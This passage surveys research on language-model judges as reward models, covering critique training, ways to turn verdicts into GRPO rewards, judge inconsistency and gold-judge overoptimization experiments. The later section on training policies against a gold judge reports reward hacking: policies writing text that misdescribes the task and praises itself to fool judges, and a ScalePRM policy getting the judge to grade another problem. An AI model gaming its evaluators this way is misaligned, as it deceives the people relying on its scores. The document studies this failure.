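Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ReflectRM*, trained a judge to compare critiques as well as responses. They sampled several critiques of each preference pair, matched one that reached the right verdict with one that reached the wrong verdict, and trained the judge to pick the better critique. Because both tasks are choices between two texts, one model could learn them in the same training run. The best mixture had four response comparisons for every critique comparison.

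The judge also uses this skill after training:

1. It writes eight critiques of the two responses.
2. A program picks one as the anchor by looking at the least probable 10% of tokens in each critique. The critique whose doubtful tokens are the least improbable on average becomes the anchor.
3. The judge compares each of the other seven critiques with the anchor.
4. Those that beat the anchor vote on the verdict. If none do, or the vote is tied, the anchor's verdict is added.

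With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 72.7% before training and 73.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Mixed training raised it to 75.2%, and adding the voting procedure raised it to 76.4%. Across five benchmarks, the share of pairs that the judge got right in both orders rose from 54.3% to 64.5%. The voting procedure takes 15 generations per comparison, about twice as many as a plain vote among eight critiques.

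The mixed data itself seems to have helped, since the same number of ordinary comparisons gave a smaller gain. But the verdict still determines which critique is labeled better, so the judge learns to prefer a careless critique that happens to reach the right verdict over a careful one that reaches the wrong one.

### RightDiff

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, take up this problem by rewarding the judge for finding the differences that matter. Their judge works in four stages:

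1. It lists the differences between the two responses and marks each as material, such as a factual error, or immaterial, such as length.
2. It turns the material differences into a rubric.
3. It compares the responses on each criterion.
4. It weighs the results and gives a verdict.

A much larger Qwen model wrote the training examples. When it wrote the rubric, it saw the prompt and the list of differences but not the responses, so that it could not invent criteria to favour one of them. The researchers threw out examples with the wrong verdict or inaccurate quotations. They fine-tuned the judge on 50,000 examples, then used reinforcement learning on 5,000 pairs that it had judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts.

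During reinforcement learning, a second model compares the judge's differences and criteria with a reference list from the verified examples. The reward is

reward = (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) × (sum of match scores / number of reference items)

Each claim can match only one reference item, so a vague remark can't be credited more than once. Claims beyond the number of reference items don't count, so a longer list brings no advantage. Without that limit, the average number of differences per pair rose from 3.3 to 8.1.

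For the blue-sky critiques, this reward might be 0.8 for the one that identified the false cause, 0.1 for the one that relied on length and 0 for the others. The advantages would be about 1.72, −0.37, −0.67 and −0.67. Training would now discourage the critique that relied on length, even though its verdict was right.

The results for the 8-billion-parameter judge show what happens without the second factor. "Spurious correctness" is the percentage of right verdicts without support from the reference evidence:

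| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Spurious correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5 |
| Plus reward for the verdict alone | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6 |
| Plus RightDiff's reward | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1 |

Rewarding only the verdict improved one benchmark score but nearly doubled the share of unsupported verdicts. RightDiff's low share is less surprising, because its reward is based on much the same thing as this measure. A separate test used reasons that human annotators had agreed on, which another model put into the required format. The fine-tuned judge recovered 68.3% of these reasons. This fell to 54.1% after training that rewarded only the verdict and rose to 79.6% with RightDiff's reward.

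The judge is more accurate than the other models in the paper's comparison, but the larger versions of RM-R1, J1 and EvalPlanner score higher on both benchmarks, so the paper's claim of state-of-the-art accuracy holds only within that comparison. Training on the judge's preferences raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy's Arena-Hard score from 51.3 to 56.4, while training on preferences from an earlier Skywork scalar model raised it to 55.1.

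### Half the guesses are right

With only two possible verdicts, a judge that guesses is right half the time. Suppose a judge reasons soundly about 60 pairs out of 100, always reaching the right verdict, and guesses on the other 40. About 20 guesses will be right, so a quarter of the roughly 80 rewarded critiques will contain reasoning unrelated to the verdict. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem when filtering critiques by their verdicts, so they supplied reference solutions, which open-ended prompts usually lack.

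The sickle-cell example in the RM-R1 paper shows how hard such reasoning can be to spot. The judge compared two lists of symptoms and chose the one the researchers considered better. It criticized the other list for including vision loss, which it called untypical. But vision loss is a recognized complication of sickle-cell disease, which can damage the retina. The paper presents this critique as an example of accurate, content-based judgment.

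Making the verdict harder to guess reduces the problem. If the judge has to be right with the two responses shown in both orders, two independent random guesses succeed a quarter of the time. *Think-RM* (2025) includes a version with six possible verdicts, from −3 to 3 without zero, which express the strength of the preference as well as its direction. A random guess would match the exact verdict one time in six, though it would get the direction right half the time.

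Neither change removes a consistent bias. A judge that always prefers the longer response gives the same verdict in both orders and is rewarded whenever the longer response is better.

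## How does a judge's verdict become a reward?

GRPO needs a number for every response the policy samples, but most judges compare two responses and name the better one. Developers have four main ways to turn such judgments into rewards, and the costs differ widely for a group of eight responses:

| Conversion | A response's reward | Judgments for eight responses |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict word | The judge's probability that it beats a reference response | 8 |
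| Written score | The score the judge writes, often averaged over several samples | 8 per sample |
| Win rate against references | The share of n reference responses that it beats | 8 × n |
| Ranking within the group | The number of other sampled responses that it beats | 28 if the judge compares every pair |

### The probability of the verdict word

The reward can be the probability the judge assigns to the verdict word, just as the probability of "Yes" served as the score for judges of mathematical solutions. In the usual setup, described in *RRC*, the policy writes a reference response by greedy decoding (taking the most probable token at every step). The judge compares each sampled response with this reference, and the reward is the probability it assigns to a verdict favouring the sampled response.

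The verdict's probability is less useful as a reward when the judge reasons first. Once the judge has written that response A gives the correct cause and response B a false one, "A" is almost the only possible continuation. Its probability then measures how clearly this critique points to a verdict, which has little to do with how much better A is. Most of the judge's uncertainty is about which critique it will write, and that can't be estimated from a single critique.

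The RRC researchers measured the effect in a judge that reasons about one response and then labels its quality. The probability of the positive label was below 0.1 for 42.3% of the responses, above 0.9 for 46.0%, and in between for only 11.7%. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found the same narrowing in judges prompted without further training. When GPT-4o scored single responses from RewardBench, the standard deviation of its probability distribution over the possible scores was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

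Suppose four answers to the blue-sky question have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.01 of beating the reference. GRPO turns these into advantages of about 0.59, 0.56, 0.59 and −1.73. The update makes the bad answer less likely but reinforces the other three almost equally, even if one of them is clearly the best. If the judge instead compares the four answers with each other, and they win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons, the advantages are about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The update now reinforces the best answer most and makes the third-best less likely.

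Probabilities cause a different problem once the policy stops writing bad answers. Values of 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.98 give advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A difference of 0.01, which may be chance, therefore produces a full-sized update. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with written scores. As a policy improves, the scores of its responses to one prompt fall within a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 0.9. In the paper's example, repeated scores for the same response varied about as much as scores for different responses.

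### Written scores

A judge that writes whole-number scores often gives two responses the same score. Wang and colleagues found that, on a scale from 1 to 9, GPT-4o's most probable scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs, and Llama 3.1 8B's tied on 35%.

Averaging over the score probabilities breaks many of these ties. Suppose a judge gives response A a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and response B a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. The most probable score is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.4 and 3.6. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves more generally that the most probable score can hide such a difference while the average preserves it. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. For Llama 3.1 8B scoring single responses without reasoning, averaging raised RewardBench accuracy from 72.2% to 79.3%. With reasoning, accuracy rose only from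 69.6% to 72.7%, because the score probabilities were less spread out.

Reasoning made these averaged scores less accurate in 30 of 40 tests. This seems to conflict with the evidence that judges do better when they write a critique first. However, much of that evidence comes from judges that pick a winner, and the smaller models in this study also needed reasoning for that task. The judges in this study also wrote only brief explanations, and three of the four were general-purpose models rather than trained evaluators.

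Averaging the scores from several critiques recovers some of the lost spread, but each extra critique adds another full round of judging.

### Comparing responses within the group

The comparison scheme with the fewest judgments needs only four for eight responses. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) splits the group into random pairs, rewards the winners, penalizes the losers and drops ties. The shortest winner gets the largest reward, to discourage padding. The weakness is that rewards depend on the random pairing, so the second-best response is penalized if its opponent is the best one.

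Comparing every pair of responses removes the luck of which opponents each one faces, but the number of judgments grows with the square of the group size, so sixteen responses need 120. *ArenaRL* uses a knockout tournament as a compromise. The judge first compares each sampled response with the policy's greedy response, and the scores seed the tournament so that strong responses don't eliminate each other early. A response's rank depends mainly on how long it survives. With eight responses, including the greedy one, the seeding and the tournament take seven comparisons each.

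Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, ran a direct test of these choices. They kept the policy, judge and training data the same and changed only the conversion. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, wrote research reports using web search, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model judged them. Their tournaments used random draws, repeated several times:

| Conversion | Judgments per prompt | Hours for first pass | Score after first pass | Score after second pass |
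|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores (best of five methods) | 8 | about 11 | 42.8 | 50.7 |
| Every pair | 28 | 89 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Three knockout tournaments | 21 | 68 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Four knockout tournaments | 28 | 73 | 46.3 | 55.0 |

Comparisons did better than separate scores after the first pass through the data, but by the second, the best method with separate scores had caught up with comparing every pair. Adding one repeat moved the tournament scores by several points in opposite directions. Each result comes from a single run, so much of this may be chance. The same model also judged both the training and the final evaluation, which could inflate the scores. Comparisons may well help, but these runs can't show by how much.

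### Verdicts that go in circles

A ranking is only possible if the verdicts are consistent. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, none of the three is best. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for such cycles in verdicts on three models' responses to the same instructions in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts formed cycles on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in strength, and on 8.5% when they were close. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% regardless of the gap in strength. Coin flips would produce cycles 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than guessing on this measure.

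Both judges are old, and current ones are probably more consistent. But the responses in a GRPO group all come from one policy, so they tend to be close in quality, and GPT-4-Turbo had the most trouble with responses like that. A group of eight contains 56 sets of three, and at a rate of 8.5%, almost five of them would be cycles. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that rewording the judge's instructions brought only limited improvement in earlier work that tried six prompt templates.

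Cycles also remove the benefit of ranking. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. The win counts are 2, 2, 2 and 0, which give advantages of about 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73, almost the same as those from the collapsed probabilities.

### Ranking-based rewards in RRC

The RRC paper first tests whether a judge's accuracy carries over to the policy. It trains a scalar model and a judge from the same Llama 3.2 3B model on HelpSteer3, a set of about 40,500 preference pairs. Both learn from the same labels, but the judge also learns from the annotators' written reasons.

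The judge scored well above the scalar model on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Most of this lead disappeared when the researchers used each model to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, with the judge's verdict probability as its reward. The judge's policy scored 31.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.8% on Arena-Hard v2, while the scalar model's policy scored 30.5% and 7.0%. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, the judge's policy was ahead on both benchmarks but trailed 48.3 to 49.8 on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real user prompts.

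The researchers blamed the conversion and built a reward from verdicts alone:

1. The judge compares every pair of responses in the group, or compares each response with a set of anchors. The anchors are responses that a fixed reference policy wrote before training.
2. The judge can repeat each comparison eight times, and the majority decides.
3. If the judge compared the responses with each other, a program removes any cycles.
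4. Each response's reward is 0.1 times the number of responses or anchors that it beats.

The program removes cycles by following the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. Suppose A beats B by 8 votes to 0, B beats C by 7 to 1, and C beats A by 5 to 3. The ranking A > B > C contradicts six votes: none on the first comparison, one on the second and five on the third. C > A > B contradicts ten and B > C > A contradicts twelve, so A > B > C wins. Checking every ranking is slow for larger groups, so the program accepts the most lopsided comparisons first and skips any that would complete a cycle.

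These are the results with 8-billion-parameter reward models and a policy that reasons before it responds:

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 8.2 |
| Verdict probability, with reasoning | 35.8 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| Verdict probability, without reasoning | 35.1 | 8.0 | not given |
| Ranking within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 13.2 |
| Ranking within the group, eight votes | 40.0 | 10.4 | 15.2 |
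| Eight anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 10.6 |
| Eight anchors, eight votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 11.8 |

The paper's main claims are gains from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 8.0% to 11.2% on Arena-Hard v2, each measured against the probability method that did better on that benchmark. Language models grade both benchmarks, but the policy also improved on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with known answers. It scored 41.2% after training on verdict probabilities with reasoning and 48.6% after training with anchors and voting.

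More judge calls alone don't explain the ranking methods' gain. Using 3-billion-parameter reward models, the researchers also tested the probability method with as many judge calls as the ranking methods. Its best AlpacaEval 2 score was 32.8%, compared with 36.4% for ranking within the group and 35.8% for anchors. Averaging the probabilities over several critiques, which should restore some of the lost spread, gave only 30.1%.

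The paper presents anchors as a way to reduce the number of comparisons, but they do this only when there are fewer than about half as many anchors as responses in the group. With eight responses and eight anchors, the judge makes 64 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair of responses would take 28. The shorter training time must therefore have some other cause.

Once the program has removed all cycles, ranking within the group always gives eight responses rewards of 0.7, 0.6 and so on down to 0, whether they are nearly identical or wildly different. The paper's further argument that win counts reflect how far apart two responses are in quality therefore can't hold for this ranking. Anchors keep some information about that distance, since two responses that beat the same six anchors get the same reward. But anchors stop being useful once every response in a group beats all eight, because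 the rewards are then equal and give GRPO no training signal.

### Training a judge to score one response

Another way to avoid the conversion problem is to train a judge whose written scores are good enough to use directly as rewards. Preference pairs contain no scores, so the training can rely only on which of the two responses was preferred.

In *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the judge writes four critiques of each response in a pair, each ending in a score from 0 to 10. A critique of the preferred response earns 1 if its score is above the rejected response's average, and −1 if not. A critique of the rejected response earns 1 if its score is below the preferred response's average, and −1 if not. Suppose the preferred response gets 7, 8, 6 and 4 and the rejected one gets 5, 7, 5 and 3. The averages are 6.25 and 5, so training discourages the critique that gave the preferred response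 a 4 and the one that gave the rejected response a 7. For pairs that annotators marked "much better", a critique earns 1 only if its score is on the correct side of the other response's average by more than a point.

The researchers also tried a reward closer to the Bradley-Terry loss, the average sigmoid of the score differences, but training collapsed. This reward keeps rising as the gap between scores widens, even when the scores are already in the right order. They think GRPO's normalization then magnified the remaining differences and drove the scores towards the ends of the scale.

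IRPM, a pairwise judge and a scalar model were all trained on the same 21,000 pairs, starting from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. IRPM averaged 77.1% on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, compared with 77.7% for the pairwise judge and 71.6% for the scalar model. Across the paper's benchmarks, IRPM gave both responses the same score in 8.2% of pairs. Averaging eight scores reduced these ties to 0.47% and raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 77.2% to 81.4%.

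The main advantage over pairwise judges is speed. For a group of eight, IRPM writes eight judgments, while the pairwise method that Song and colleagues used for comparison needs 32. They also timed three reward models built on the same 32-billion-parameter model, including the pairwise judge RM-R1:

| Reward model | Hours to train it | Hours to train the policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 21 | 38 | 59 |
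| IRPM | 82 | 47 | 129 |
| RM-R1 | 60 | 108 | 168 |

Training on IRPM's scores raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy from 47.9% to 54.0% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Averaging four scores per response raised it to 56.6%, ahead of RM-R1, but cancels the saving in judgments. IRPM also beat a scalar model, but it was an older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model that wasn't trained on the same pairs. Results on an exam with fixed answers are also little evidence of how well the method works for open-ended writing such as condolence letters.

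Separate scores can also be inconsistent, because a judge that makes up new criteria for each response may hold two responses to different standards. In *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), the judge instead writes one set of criteria from the prompt alone, much as EvalPlanner writes its plan, and uses it to score every response from 0 to 10 in half points. In a test with Qwen3-Max as an untrained judge, shared criteria raised accuracy over ordinary scoring by 0.6 points on RewardBench, which has two responses per prompt, and by about three points on both RewardBench 2, which has four, and RM-Bench, which has six.

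A 4-billion-parameter judge first learned to imitate about 2,200 examples from Qwen3-Max, then trained with reinforcement learning on 5,700 preference pairs. For each pair, the judge writes four sets of criteria and applies each set twice to both responses. The reward for a set of criteria is the fraction of score comparisons in which the preferred response scores higher. Each evaluation is also compared with evaluations of the other response, and its reward is the fraction of those comparisons in which the preferred response scores higher. The criteria therefore get their own training signal, even though the pairs contain no labels for them.

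Hu and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with groups of eight responses:

| Reward model | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 66.5 | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| CompassJudger1, 32 billion parameters | 74.7 | 13.6 | 39.4 |
| Same method without shared criteria | 72.1 | 13.5 | 39.9 |
| CE-RM, 4 billion parameters | 77.6 | 18.2 | 49.1 |

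The most informative comparison is with the judge that has no shared criteria, and the difference is large for a change in when the judge writes its criteria. The experiment did not include a scalar reward model or a judge that compares responses, so it is better evidence for shared criteria than for choosing pointwise judges over those alternatives.

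## Which kind is more reliable, on benchmarks and in training?

A fair comparison would give a scalar model and a judge the same training data, backbone and amount of compute, then use each to train a policy. Hardly any study does all of this. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, for example, built its scalar models from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The team tried and failed to build a judge from the same model, then switched to a 49-billion-parameter model that already reasoned before answering. Any gap between the scalar models and the judge therefore partly reflects their different backbones.

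Differences in training data can matter just as much. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) asked several language models whether an article supported its summary. None had been trained for this task, and the best reached a correlation of 0.50 with human ratings, while an older model trained on such ratings reached 0.59. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the judges and had large reasoning budgets, agreed with each other 89% of the time. The human raters agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so the two models probably shared a standard that differed from the raters'. This is good evidence for training a scorer on the task at hand, but weak evidence on whether it should write a critique.

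### Familiar and unfamiliar data

In 2024, Mahan and colleagues trained scalar models and judges from the same Llama 3.1 8B model on the same preference pairs. When trained on general instructions, the two kinds were about equally accurate on new pairs from the same source, but the judge that wrote critiques scored higher on RewardBench. Much of that lead came from safety prompts, where it scored 91.0%, compared with 81.8% for the best model that didn't reason.

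The gap was much wider when the researchers trained on UltraInteract, a set of math, coding and logic problems. On new pairs from UltraInteract, the models that didn't reason were right about 94% of the time, compared with 90.2% for the judge trained on its own critiques. On RewardBench's reasoning prompts, which cover similar skills in a different form, the scalar model did worse than guessing, apparently because it had learned patterns peculiar to UltraInteract. On the same prompts, a judge trained on the verdict alone scored 70.8%, an untrained judge that reasoned scored 76.6%, and the judge trained on its own critiques scored 87.2%.

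These tests used the same data and backbone throughout, but the judges used more compute. Each judge's verdict was a majority vote over 32 critiques, whereas a scalar model ran once. For the judge trained on general instructions, voting added 3.8 points on RewardBench. Without voting, it would have scored about 78%, roughly the same as the judge trained on the verdict alone. For the judge trained on UltraInteract, voting added 4.9 points, far too little to explain the lead on reasoning prompts.

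*GRAM* (2025) reports the same pattern, with scalar models ahead on familiar data and judges ahead on unfamiliar data. The paper suggests that a strong language model easily overfits when it only has to map a response to a number. A judge has to process instructions and two responses in one text, which makes the task noisier and harder to memorize. Judges can also do better on familiar problems that require reasoning. In one comparison from the survey by Liu and colleagues, a judge and a scalar model with the same base model each picked the best of 16 solutions to grade-school maths problems. The judge chose correctly 93.4% of the time and the scalar model 91.0%.

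### Hidden states and token probabilities

Since the backbone can be identical, it is not obvious why the output format should affect generalization. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* isolates one possible cause by comparing a reward model that has a reward head with an implicit reward model, which has none. The implicit model scores a response by β times the log of p/p_ref, the quantity DPO uses, which measures how much more probable training has made the response. It is not a judge, because it gives no verdict in words. The researchers trained both types from the same backbones, on the same pairs, with the same Bradley-Terry loss.

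To see how the two types learn, suppose that training leaves the hidden states alone and changes only the final layer. One update on a preference pair then changes the reward head's score for some new response in proportion to

h_new · (h_chosen − h_rejected)

The score rises if the new response's hidden state is more like the chosen response's than the rejected one's. Hidden states largely encode meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen response should also score higher, even if the two share no words.

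In an implicit reward model, the same update makes the tokens of the chosen response more probable. Probabilities at each position must add up to 1, so raising the probability of "yes" can lower that of "certainly" where either would fit. The update can therefore lower the score of a response that says the same thing as the chosen one in different words.

The researchers tested this with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four chosen responses that agreed and four rejected responses that disagreed. After training, both the reward head and the implicit model ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the reward head was still right every time, but the implicit model was right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had pushed the implicit model toward ranking the paraphrases the wrong way.

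Results on real preference data are less extreme. These are average accuracies for six backbones with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test data | Reward head | Implicit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same source | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Same source, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Same source | 97.1 | 97.2 |
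| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The reward head generalizes better than the implicit model to new wording, but not to new subjects. After training on chat, the implicit model scored ten points higher than the reward head on mathematics and code, and the paper does not establish why.

An earlier explanation for the weakness of implicit models was that they have to learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. The researchers tested this with the puzzle of finding a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Such a route is easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time but could not produce any valid ones, which makes this explanation unlikely.

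A judge that answers "Yes" or "No" without reasoning also reads its score from a token probability, but it is a different probability. The model has already processed the whole response, and the only token in question is the verdict. If w_Yes and w_No are the language head's rows of weights for the two words, then

log(p(Yes) / p(No)) = (w_Yes − w_No) · h

This has the same form as a reward head, with a single row of weights applied to the last hidden state, and the paper finds that its main conclusions about reward heads also hold for these judges. Replacing the head with a verdict word should therefore change little by itself, so a judge's better generalization has to come from something else, such as its reasoning.

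Mahan and colleagues' results only partly fit this, because the judge they trained on the verdict alone beat the scalar model on RewardBench. But that judge compared two responses in one text, while the judges in the implicit-reward study rated one response at a time.

### Training policies against a gold judge

Accuracy on a fixed set of responses only partly predicts how well a judge or scalar model will work in training. In *RRC*, most of a judge's lead over a scalar model trained on the same data disappeared when each was used to train a policy. The usual failure in training is reward overoptimization, a form of reward hacking in which the reward keeps rising while quality stalls and then falls.

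Measuring whether a policy is exploiting its judge's errors requires a second scorer that doesn't train the policy directly. A design that goes back to work by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton treats the scores of a large "gold" judge as correct. The gold judge labels the data for training smaller judges, the smaller judges train policies, and the gold judge then grades the policies. If the smaller judge's reward rises while the gold score falls, the policy is exploiting errors that the smaller judge makes and the gold judge doesn't.

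Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used this design to compare judges that reason with judges that don't. The researchers, at Meta and Yale, chose gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. It scored responses from 0 to 9, which gave about 164,000 training examples for judges built from Qwen3 models:

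- The non-reasoning judges had 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters and learned to write the score immediately.
- The reasoning judges had 1.7, 4 or 8 billion parameters. They first learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning along with its scores, then trained with GRPO. The reward was (81 − error²) / 81, so a judge that wrote 6 where the gold judge gave 9 earned 0.89.

The study didn't include a scalar reward model, and neither kind of judge has a reward head. A non-reasoning judge writes its score as a token, and the policy's reward is the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. These judges also learned from the gold judge's scores rather than from preference pairs with a Bradley-Terry loss. Still, a scalar model might well have failed in the same way, since judges that answer immediately seem to generalize much like reward heads.

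The judges then supplied the reward for training three policies, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, for up to 1,200 steps. With non-reasoning judges, the reward climbed until most policies received the maximum of 9. The gold score rose and then fell for every size of judge. With larger judges, it peaked higher and fell later. Penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point didn't prevent the fall.

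With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the reward also approached the maximum, but this time the gold score rose with it. Progress was slow for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then suddenly sped up. The policies trained with these judges were excellent by the study's own measure.

The researchers then inspected more than 100 responses from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge. In all of them, the policy wrote text aimed at the judge instead of doing what the user asked. This text misdescribed the task and claimed the response was good, and the gold judge gave it high scores. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn against this pattern, but that did not fix the problem.

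The trick also worked on a judge unconnected with the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy scored 89.6%, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and not far below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It did worse on the hard prompts, scoring 39.1%. A Llama policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, almost level with o3 on both, again by misleading the judge. GPT-4.1 and o3 date from 2025, and newer judges may be harder to fool this way.

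In these runs, the policies trained with reasoning judges found a hack that also worked on the gold judge. The reward and the gold score therefore never diverged, even though neither still tracked quality. Their agreement does not show that reasoning judges resist reward hacking.

The team's further experiments suggest why. This table gives each judge's agreement with the gold judge on fixed responses, on a scale where 100 is perfect, and what the gold judge made of the resulting policies:

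| Judge | Agreement | Gold score of its policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| The same, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned by GRPO alone | 86.0 | Stays low |
| 8 billion, imitating short reasoning (43 tokens on average) | 79.9 | Falls most among imitators |
| 8 billion, imitating medium reasoning (200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better, but below long reasoning |
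| 4 billion, imitating long reasoning | 85.9 | Very high |
| 8 billion, imitating long reasoning (982 tokens) | 89.3 | Very high |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge on fixed responses was a poor predictor of how well the policies trained with it would score. The 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, yet its policies got low gold scores. The successful judges were the ones that had learned to copy the gold judge's long reasoning. A judge that copies this reasoning may well copy its errors too, so responses that the small judge overrates would also tend to be overrated by the gold judge. The study doesn't test this directly, but it would explain why judges that reasoned without having imitated the gold judge did no better than judges that didn't reason.

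The reasoning judges also used far more compute. Training a policy took 32 GPUs, and running the judge took another 32.

Judges that reason about mathematics can fail just as badly, but the failure is easier to detect because the problems have known answers. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a policy that earned perfect rewards by getting the judge to grade something other than the assigned problem, while its accuracy on test problems was close to zero. When the reward was based on the share of correct steps, policies learned to split solutions into many trivial steps or merge everything into one, depending on the reward formula.

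### The opposite result in creative writing

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* ran a similar experiment on stories and got nearly the opposite answer. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes, and it was right 79% of the time. It labelled pairs of stories to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Half of these judges learned to give a verdict immediately, and the other half learned through GRPO to reason first. The judges then trained policies with online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories and the judge picks the better story in each pair.

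The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the answer-only judges did at every size. But in seven of eight settings, the gold judge rated the policy trained with the answer-only judge higher. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, that policy led by 135 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning a little over two thirds of comparisons. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, the lead was 302 points. Policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further after their peak, by an average of 130 points compared with 60. The leads were statistically clear in five of the eight settings, although that calculation leaves out chance variation between training runs.

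Training the judge for longer didn't always help either. A reasoning judge that agreed with the gold judge 79.2% of the time trained a better policy than a later version that agreed 82.3% of the time. Making the judge larger helped more reliably. Replacing a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the peak rating of a 4-billion-parameter policy from 1,488 to 1,719.

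The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. The reasoning judges in the story experiment learned through GRPO alone, without copying a gold judge's reasoning, and judges trained that way also produced poor policies in the Meta experiment by Liu and colleagues. In each study, the winning judges also used the same format as the gold judge, which reasoned in the Meta experiment and answered immediately in the story experiment. Each result may therefore partly reflect a preference that the gold judge shares with judges of its own type.

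The stories show signs of this. At the peak of one answer-only run, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line. When the researchers asked a different and much larger Qwen3 model to compare the best policies from two settings, it preferred the answer-only policy in 42 of 80 cases, close to what chance would produce.

### Different scores for equally good responses

Benchmarks mostly test whether a good response outscores a bad one. In training, the scores given to equally good responses also matter. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discretizing Reward Models* that scalar models often give clearly different scores to responses that deserve the same one, a failure they call oversensitivity.

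Their example is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". The winner of any event that year is a correct answer. An early Skywork scalar model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, −1.7 to Barbora Strýcová, −15.4 to Juan Sebastián Cabal and −19.3 to Robert Farah, though all four won titles that year. It gave Jack Sock, a wrong answer, −18.8, which is higher than Farah's score.

If a policy sampled the four right answers as one group, GRPO would compute advantages of about 1.01, 0.96, −0.74 and −1.23. The update would push the policy toward naming Djokovic and away from naming Farah, about as strongly as if Farah were a wrong answer. This is harmless for a tennis question, but the same thing happens with any feature that the reward model scores slightly higher, such as a cautious tone, and the policy can keep raising its reward by adding more of it.

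A reward model can rank perfectly and still have this problem. Suppose quality comes in whole steps, and the score equals the quality plus an error of up to half a step in either direction. A better response then always outscores a worse one, so the model gets 100% on an ordinary benchmark. Yet two equally good responses almost never get the same score. If differences smaller than a fraction ε of a step count as ties, and errors are spread evenly over their range, then

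share of equally good pairs that tie = ε(2 − ε)

With ε = 0.1, only 19% of these pairs count as ties. Raising ε to 0.5 increases this to 75%, but then 12.5% of the pairs that really are one step apart no longer count as clearly different.

Viswanathan and colleagues' remedy is to group scores that the model can't reliably tell apart, which needs no further training:

1. The reward model scores each response four times with dropout, which switches off a random 2% of the network's units on each pass. The spread of the four scores indicates how uncertain the model is.
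2. From the scores and their spreads, a program estimates the probability that two responses' true scores lie within a chosen distance, for example 10 points.
3. It puts responses into the same cluster only if this probability exceeds a threshold, such as 80%, for every pair in the cluster.
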